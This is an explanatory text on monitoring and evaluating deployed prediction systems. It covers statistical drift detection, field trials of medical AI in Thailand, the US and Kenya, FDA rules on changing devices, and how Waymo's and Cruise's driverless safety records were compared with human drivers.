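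A rollback withdraws a new version of a model and restores the old one. Breck and colleagues advised teams to practise rollbacks in normal conditions, so that they don't first discover in an emergency that the old model no longer works. A rollback stops further harm from the new version, but it does not undo decisions already made. It may also fail to restore the old behaviour if the company has trained other models on the faulty version's outputs, or if a data source has changed in the meantime.

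### Late and missing labels

All of these comparisons are easier when the correct answers arrive quickly. An advertiser learns within moments whether somebody clicked, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. Breck and colleagues advised teams that face long waits to regularly have people label a sample of logged inputs. They also warned against relying on average accuracy, since it could rise by 1% worldwide while accuracy in one country fell by 50%. The labelled sample must therefore be large enough to cover the groups that matter.

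Some labels never arrive because the system's decisions prevent them. A lender that refuses an application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. If it retrains its model only on the loans it made, the model's past decisions shape its future training data. Sculley and colleagues called this a direct feedback loop, and suggested adding some randomness to the decisions or protecting part of the data from the model's influence. For a lender, that would mean approving a few loans that the model would have refused. The lender would lose money on some of them, but would get labels it could not otherwise obtain.

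In medicine, obtaining a label may require a specialist's time or a further test. Dolin and colleagues report that clinicians often check deployed models by hand and at irregular intervals, and may notice a decline in performance only after it has harmed patients. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Hundreds of hospitals were using one sepsis-warning model before outside researchers reported in 2021 that it performed poorly.

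### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

When labels do arrive, engineers naturally want to look at the results often. Standard statistical tests assume that they will look once, at a time fixed in advance. If each weekly check uses new data and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm after n checks is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after 14 weeks and reaches 93% after a year, even if the model has not changed. It rises more slowly when each check adds new data to the old, because the checks overlap. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 100 such checks on samples that grew from 20 to 1,000 observations, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. The standard method kept to that rate when they checked once but soon exceeded it when they checked repeatedly.

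One remedy is to make each check stricter than the last. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however long monitoring lasts, engineers can allow the i-th check a chance of

0.05 × 6/(π²i²)

These chances add up to exactly 5% over an endless series of checks. But to raise an alarm, the tenth check would need a result that occurs by chance only 0.03% of the time, so the method can miss real problems for a long time.

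Podkopaev and Ramdas instead used a sequential test, which allows for continuous checking from the start. It works in three steps:

1. Before deployment, calculate an upper limit U on the model's true error rate from the test data.
2. After each new label or batch of labels, calculate a lower limit L on the model's average error rate in use. The formula for L makes it wide enough to hold at every moment, and not only at one chosen in advance.
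3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε, where ε is the largest increase in errors that the company will tolerate.

If engineers set the false-alarm rate at 5%, the chance that this test will ever raise a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often they check the results. In simulations with 1,000 test cases, the original error rate was uncertain by about 2.5 percentage points. A model with a 10% error rate in testing and a tolerance of 5 points would therefore trigger an alarm only when L passed 17.5%. The test also works when labels arrive late, but the alarm will be late too.

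Its main weakness is that it tracks the average error rate since launch, so a long good record can hide a new problem. Suppose a model makes 10% errors for 1,000 days, then starts making 30%. With equal use each day, the average would take another 333 days to reach 15%, and the alarm would come later still. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This detects sudden changes sooner, but it no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm and guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms.

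### Monitoring with only a few labels

Later researchers tried to reduce the number of labels that sequential tests need. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a method that uses no labels and instead estimates when the model is likely to be wrong. Its false-alarm guarantee depends on assumptions about the quality of those estimates, and these assumptions are hard to check without labels.

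Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from a second model, which acts as a judge. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate ≈ judge's rate on unchecked outputs + (human rate − judge's rate on checked outputs)

Suppose the judge marks 8% of 1,500 unchecked answers as wrong. People check 100 other answers and find 12 errors, while the judge finds only nine in the same 100. The judge is missing errors, so the estimate rises to 8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%. The corrected estimate is unbiased even when the judge is inaccurate, but an inaccurate judge makes the estimate less precise and delays the alarm.

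Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step they had one human-labelled answer and 15 unlabelled ones, and from step 200 they introduced questions that the model could not answer. The average error rate exceeded the limit at step 280. A sequential test that used only human labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and the combined method did so at about step 500. The alarm came at about step 450 when they used GPT-4.1 as the judge and a version of the method that adjusted how much it relied on the judge.

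This improvement is useful but modest. Even the best version needed about 170 steps to detect the problem, and the researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many companies would find too high. The method also needs the human-labelled answers to be a random sample, so the correction will be wrong if people check only the answers that users complain about.

Dolin and colleagues propose a wider procedure for medical AI. Hospitals would first test for a change in the data, then test whether the model's performance had fallen by more than a preset limit. If it had, they would identify the groups of patients affected and collect new labels from them. This separates harmless shifts from harmful ones, so staff know where to focus. However, tests for changes in data with many variables often miss real shifts, and a hospital that checked performance only after such a test found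 a change could miss a decline in performance too. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing suitable tests and coping with scarce labels remain open problems.

### When logs can support a claim about performance

Companies also collect large amounts of data for billing, debugging or legal compliance, and may use it as evidence that a system works well. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that accurate records can still be poor evidence for a comparison. Their main example is California's disengagement reports, but people could make the same mistakes with any deployed system.

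If a company updates its customer-service chatbot and then logs half as many transfers to human staff, the chatbot may have become better at solving problems or worse at recognising when a customer needs a person. The company may also have had half as many conversations that month, or easier ones. Or the update may have changed the logging so that it misses some transfers.

Lin and colleagues call these mismatches of construct, exposure, domain and capture. They recommend an "evaluation contract", in which a company states its claim and explains how the data supports it before interpreting the numbers. For the chatbot, the company would have to define a successful conversation, count all the conversations, compare similar customers and confirm that it logged both versions the same way. Lin and colleagues use examples to argue for the contract and did not test whether it leads to better decisions.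 However, it would have exposed the main faults in comparisons of disengagement rates.

The contract cannot remove a company's interest in the result. But the company that runs a system usually has the most complete records of its use and failures, so excluding its data would often make an evaluation worse. Lin and colleagues ask companies to publish their definitions and methods, and want independent researchers to repeat the analysis where they can.

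## Medical AI in clinics, 2018 to 2026

A company's existing records leave out much of what happens around an AI system, so some medical researchers have studied the tools directly in clinics. A field trial is a planned study of a system where it will be used, with the people who will use it. In some trials researchers only watch and interview staff, while in others they assign the tool at random so they can compare results with and without it.

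### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and untreated damage can cause blindness. Google developed a model that detects this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the model with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The patients were appropriate for the test, but the photographs were all "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess, while working clinics also produce some that are not.

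For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven Thai clinics. The nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly and in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Patients whose images were rejected had to come back, although some could not easily take another day off work or make the trip again. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload over a slow connection, which limited how many people a clinic could screen in a day.

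An accuracy score that covers only the images a model accepts does not fall when patients whose images are rejected go unscreened. Suppose a model detects 90% of the disease in acceptable images but rejects the images of 20% of patients, and half of those patients never return. One patient in ten then goes unscreened, and the clinic detects 81% of all disease.

Rejecting unclear images is sensible, since a guess could miss disease. But a stricter limit on image quality sends more patients away, and a test on clear photographs cannot help anyone decide where to set that limit. Beede and colleagues recommended studying such conditions, as well as testing accuracy, before widespread deployment.

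The model performed well in a later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which followed 7,651 patients as they came in for screening. The system was 94.7% accurate and the retina specialists who checked its work were 93.5% accurate, a difference that chance could explain. Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study. Rejected images remained a problem in Thailand, at rates from 8% to 39%, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Besides an accurate model, the clinics needed better light, faster connections and a plan for the patients it could not assess.

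### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic built the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

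Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

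Their counts show what that meant on the wards, with an alert at a score of 6 or more:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors would have learned nothing new from many of the correct alerts. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

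Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about when sepsis begins. Epic had relied on billing codes, while the Michigan team also used clinical signs and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. One Michigan researcher accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, but called that definition imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan approach is closer to what a hospital needs, because a warning is of little use after treatment has started. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by reflecting that suspicion.

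One hospital's result may not apply to another. External evaluations of the original model produced AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had switched to it. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. This time the results broadly matched Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

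False alarms remained common because sepsis is rare. Among 1,000 patients of whom 33 have sepsis, a model that catches 60% of cases will find 20. If it wrongly flags 10% of the other 967 patients, staff will get 97 false alarms, and 17% of the flagged patients will have sepsis. At the four health systems, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model rescores patients repeatedly, so a hospital that acted on every high score would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Staff can silence repeat alerts for a few hours, but that does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

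The AUCs also leave out some of the sickest patients. The new model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of the cases.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

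### Testing a tool in silence

When the four health systems switched models, they kept the old one running without showing its scores to staff. Hospitals call this kind of shadow deployment a silent trial. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both models silently at the same time, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Hiding alerts from doctors during testing matters because an alert can change the evidence researchers later use to judge it. A doctor who sees a sepsis alert may order blood cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers counted those orders as signs of a suspected infection. Some false alarms could therefore have been counted as correct. The rate of sepsis did not rise noticeably after doctors began seeing the alerts, which makes a large error of this kind less likely.

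Like any shadow deployment, a silent trial cannot reveal whether busy staff would notice, believe and use the alerts.

### Members of the public and chatbots

A chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, so even a medically knowledgeable model may give poor advice to a user who leaves out an important symptom. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

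Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* describes a study that randomly assigned people to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Gulf Today's *Artificial intelligence chatbots give bad health advice, reveals new research* (2026) reported that people using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The gap was smaller for choosing the next step, which the models alone got right 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2% of the time. On both measures, people with a chatbot did no better than the control group.

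The models clearly had the medical knowledge to recognise most of the conditions, so most of the loss must have happened in the conversations. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that many participants did not know what information the model needed. Small changes in how they phrased a question led to very different answers, and the answers often mixed good and bad advice that the participants could not tell apart.

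The participants were acting out a written scenario, so this trial was less realistic than a study of patients. Someone with a real headache can answer follow-up questions about it, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type clearly, so it is hard to know whether patients would do better or worse. The three models were also out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Newer models may ask better questions, but finding out would take another trial with people. Higher exam scores would be poor evidence, because the models in this trial already did well when tested without users.

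The Oxford team argues that developers should test medical chatbots with diverse, real users before deployment, as drug companies test medicines. Ranji, a clinician, makes a similar point in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. Diagnosing patients from incomplete and disorganised information is central to medical training, and Ranji considers real triage the decisive test for AI that advises patients.

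### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, see most patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o for checking, though the officer still makes every decision. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow mark comes with advice that the officer may open, and the officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

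In the first version of the tool, from February 2024, officers had to ask for advice, which they did in only about 60% of visits. The second version, from January 2025, checked the notes automatically. Penda's staff tested it heavily before release and fixed several faults, including one in which dismissing a red alert could set off another. They found another problem only by watching officers at work. When many people used the tool at once, it responded so slowly that advice arrived after the officer had moved on. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds.

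Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the release, which ran from late January to mid-April 2025 and covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to about half of the officers in each clinic, chosen at random. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool or even that the study was about AI. These are the results for the main period, from March onwards:

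| Kind of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits for each error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The tool's effect was much smaller in its first month, when treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that chance could explain. Officers who could see the red alerts were leaving them unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not. Penda responded by coaching officers, appointing an enthusiastic colleague in each clinic to help the others, and showing officers how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20%, compared with 40% among officers who could not see the alerts. The results in the table therefore reflect both a faster tool and a campaign to get people to use it, and a clinic that only installed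 the software should expect a smaller benefit.

OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors on the panel and took part in the analysis. The blinding protects well against bias, but two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The doctors also saw only the notes, so an officer who asked the right questions but did not write down the answers would have looked careless. AI Consult encouraged officers to write more, and by the end their notes were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Better record-keeping could therefore explain part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, but it is a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions.

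The tool also had a cost in time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13 minutes without.

Penda ran AI Consult silently for officers without access and logged the alerts they would have received. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after a visit in which the tool raised several red alerts that the officer could not see. An infant in the group with the tool died early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear on screen. Reviewers judged that following the tool's advice might have prevented both deaths. Anyone planning a silent trial therefore needs to decide beforehand who will look at the hidden alerts, how quickly, and when to intervene.

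### Patient, clinician or clinic

Researchers running a randomised trial must choose what to assign at random. In the Oxford trial, they could assign individual people because each worked alone. In a clinic, assigning individual patients would mean that the same officer used the tool for one patient but not for the next.

At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study among officers with the tool. They had learned from earlier alerts to avoid the mistakes that triggered them. If they had also treated the comparison patients, those patients would have benefited too, and the tool would have seemed less useful than it was.

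| What researchers assign at random | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The most information from a given number of patients | Clinicians carry what they learn from one group to the other |
| Clinicians | Each clinician works in one way throughout | Colleagues in the same clinic share advice and patients |
| Clinics | Little contact between the groups | Few clinics, which may differ greatly |

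Penda assigned individual clinicians to the study groups, but this did not separate the groups completely. One officer in the survey described a "ripple effect on non users of AI" after the clinic's notes improved. Assigning whole clinics would have limited such effects, but with only 15 or 16 clinics, a few unusual ones could have determined the result.

Assigning clinicians or clinics also requires more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. If each clinician sees m patients, and ρ measures how alike their results are (from 0 for no more alike than any other patients' to 1 for identical), researchers must multiply the number of patients by

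1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 90 patients per clinician and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1.89. A trial with 9,000 patients would then provide about as much information as one that assigned 4,800 patients individually.

### Fewer errors, but no clear change in health

Korom and colleagues found that 3.8% of patients in the AI group did not feel better about a week after their visit, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

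A trial designed to measure patients' health began days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

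Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. In absolute terms, they estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

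The trial was too small to detect a benefit of that size reliably. By the formula used for A/B tests, the number of patients needed in each group to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% is

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 8,500

That is almost twice as many as the trial had, even before adding the extra patients needed because it assigned clinicians rather than patients. Errors are far more common. The 2025 study's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 34.5% of visits to 29%, and by the same formula, detecting that drop requires only about 900 visits per group. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference in hospital admissions and deaths, the most serious and rarest outcomes, would require more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

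This difference in numbers is the main reason researchers study errors. They can measure error rates quickly, and the rates depend closely on what the tool does. However, many patients in primary care recover even after a mistake, and others get worse despite good care. Agweyu and colleagues found better notes, more appropriate diagnoses and better treatment plans among 2,000 visits that experts reviewed. They found no improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever, treatment of high blood pressure or diagnosis of malnutrition.

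Officers also ignored much sound advice. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases and partly in another 57%. Unlike the 2025 release, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may be a better guide to what would happen in an ordinary clinic.

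Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of the quality of care. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some people apparently wanted medicine whether or not they needed it, so a clinic that judged itself by how many patients returned might have mistaken overprescribing for good care.

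Two weeks may also be too short to see some of the benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping to catch a baby's heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Finding the defect early could affect the child's health for years. But one case isn't enough to tell how often the tool helps or how often it wastes an officer's time. Together, the two Kenyan studies provide good evidence that the tool improves records and fairly good evidence that it improves decisions. They make a large short-term effect on health unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

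### How the United States regulates changing devices

In the United States, companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many kinds of medical AI. The first eye-screening system to get this permission, in 2018, was tested beforehand in a trial of 900 primary-care patients, according to Retinal Physician. It detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly identified 90.7% of the others as not having it.

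Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report some malfunctions and any deaths or serious injuries the device may have caused. The FDA can also order a study after release for certain higher-risk devices. These rules suit a broken pump better than a prediction model. When a sepsis model fails to raise an alert, staff see only a late diagnosis and may never suspect the software. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mainly by Google staff, argues that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring generative AI. It recommends silent trials, pilots and staged releases first, followed by active checks on how people's use of the system changes.

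Dolin and colleagues point out that the FDA's guidelines for medical software already encourage statistically valid monitoring of products in use, but the review they cite found a surveillance plan for only 9% of registered AI tools. Some of the other 91% may still be monitored, since a company can monitor its product without describing a plan, and hospitals can run their own checks. But doctors and patients can't judge monitoring that nobody has described to them.

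An update that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review, which is slow for software that its makers want to improve every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, an eye-screening company might plan to support a new camera and commit to a minimum accuracy on that camera's photographs. If the update met that minimum, the company could release it without another application. Adding a different disease would usually fall outside the plan and require a new review.

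Such a plan makes updates faster, and the company can't change the test criteria on its own once the FDA has agreed to them. Its value depends on what the company promises to test. A plan that covered only clear photographs would have the same gap as Google's early test, however strict its accuracy limit.

The FDA never reviews some medical software. A 2016 law exempts certain tools that advise clinicians, as long as the clinicians can review the reasons for the advice themselves. General-purpose chatbots that their makers do not market for diagnosis or treatment usually fall outside the device rules too. Hospitals may then have to check the software themselves, but many adopt prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied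 another's alert setting could miss many more cases or overwhelm its staff with alarms.

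## Driverless fleets compared with human drivers, 2018 to 2026

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs the state's permission at each stage. At the end of October 2018, the state gave Waymo a permit to test on public roads with nobody at the wheel, according to Billington's *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California* (2018). From then on, Waymo could record how the software drove alone, without estimating what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over.

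### From test miles to safety cases

California still requires a company to test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would only rule out a rate above six crashes per 100,000 miles, which is about 30 times the human rate for reported crashes. The requirement may stop a car that is plainly unready, but the company needs other evidence that its cars are safe.

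Developers increasingly organise that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts from one broad claim, for example that a particular version of the software can carry passengers without a driver on certain streets, in dry weather, at up to 45 miles an hour. The developer breaks this into narrower claims until it can support each one with evidence. A small part of such a case might look like this:

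| Claim | Possible evidence | A finding that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects people who cross away from a crosswalk | Closed-course tests, simulation and logs from supervised driving | The software often recognises them too late to stop |
| The car stops safely if a part fails | Tests in which engineers disable one part at a time | One fault disables both the main brakes and the backup |
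| The car behaves safely after a collision | Staged and simulated crashes | The car moves off without checking for people underneath |
| Remote staff can help a stuck car quickly | Response times from a small pilot | Long waits when many cars need help at once |

Writing the claims down makes weak ones easier to find. Uber's tests in Tempe relied on the claim that an operator would watch the road and brake in time, although Uber's own video checks had produced evidence against it. After the crash, Uber's self-driving unit published a framework for safety cases, and in 2020 the standards organisation UL issued UL 4600, which covers safety cases for driverless vehicles. UL 4600 lists the hazards and evidence a developer should consider, but it does not set a required mileage or a maximum crash rate.

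The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer usually writes it and wants it to succeed. In 2009 a British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft and its crew of 14 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed the hazards that caused a fire on board. A safety case is most useful when somebody independent has the time and authority to look for flaws in it, and when the developer revises it as evidence comes in from the road.

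Waymo (2026) reports that it formally reviews each system before deployment and has published its acceptance criteria. Publishing the criteria lets outsiders judge whether they are sensible, but not whether a particular version of the software met them.

### Widening the service in steps

A safety case covers only its stated conditions, so a company has to extend it each time it enlarges the operational design domain. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, then added denser cities, airports and eventually faster roads. It usually starts with closed-course trials and then moves to phased tests on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). By November 2026 it operated in 15 American cities.

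In California, two agencies control this expansion. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers. The DMV greatly enlarged Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025, when the company was already giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News. The CPUC can take longer. It approved one Waymo filing on 14 August 2026, more than six months after the company first submitted it (CPUC, 2026).

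Waymo first carried passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time* (James, 2025). Freeways have no crosswalks and few junctions, but cars move much faster and road crews may close lanes overnight, so Waymo's millions of miles on city streets were only partial evidence of how its cars would perform on freeways.

### Cruise loses its permit

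Regulators who grant permission in steps can also withdraw it gradually, provided that they know what has happened. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main American rival in 2023. That August the CPUC allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV told the company to halve its fleet.

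On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over, as programmed, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

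A human driver caused the first collision, and Cruise could reasonably argue that its car had little time to avoid the second. The dragging was a separate failure, because the car had already stopped. Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them video. The DMV said the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it later learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole recording.

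The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it. Cruise already knew about the dragging, but nobody from the company mentioned it to the officials, and Cruise had also left it out of its account to journalists. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators more than a plan to deceive them. Even if Cruise did not plan to deceive anyone, the regulator did not get the fact it most needed to decide whether the cars could stay on the road.

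The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the safety of the cars and missing information. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

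Cruise had earlier published a comparison showing that its cars crashed less often than human drivers over a million driverless miles. Neither the comparison nor the driving it was based on had shown how a car would behave with a person trapped underneath.

### How Waymo makes its comparison

Waymo has a much longer record and explains its method in more detail. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crash rate with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same places. The calculation has six steps:

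1. **Count the miles.** Waymo includes only miles that its cars drove without a human driver.
2. **Count the crashes.** Waymo uses the crash reports that it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. It counts crashes whoever was at fault. It leaves out those in which nothing touched its car and those in which the car was legally parked, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles too.
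3. **Find the human rate.** Researchers take police crash records and total miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, and they exclude freeways.
4. **Match the districts.** They give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most.
5. **Correct for missing reports.** Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. It does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.
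6. **Calculate the difference and its uncertainty.** Waymo divides its own rate by the human rate and gives a 95% confidence interval, using statistical methods designed for counts of rare events.

Step 4 can change the result considerably. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the human rate for the same mix of districts is

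0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8

A Waymo rate of 1 would be 69% below the unadjusted average and 79% below the adjusted one. The adjustment is fair because busy streets are more dangerous for everyone, but it relies on a model of how risk varies within a county.

Step 5 also favours Waymo. If 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, the corrected rate is

reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

For the period to December 2025, the human rate corrected for under-reporting was 3.90 per million miles, which implies a reported rate of about 2.65. Waymo's rate was 0.71, which is 82% below the corrected rate and 73% below the reported one. Waymo is probably right to make the correction, because its cars record even small collisions and it must report any alleged injury. However, the 32% under-reporting figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

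These are its results for 170.7 million miles to December 2025:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | 83% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.12 | 96% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | 92% lower |

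The airbag results are especially useful because they need no correction for missing reports and do not depend on whether somebody mentions an injury. They are close to the injury results, so the correction is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

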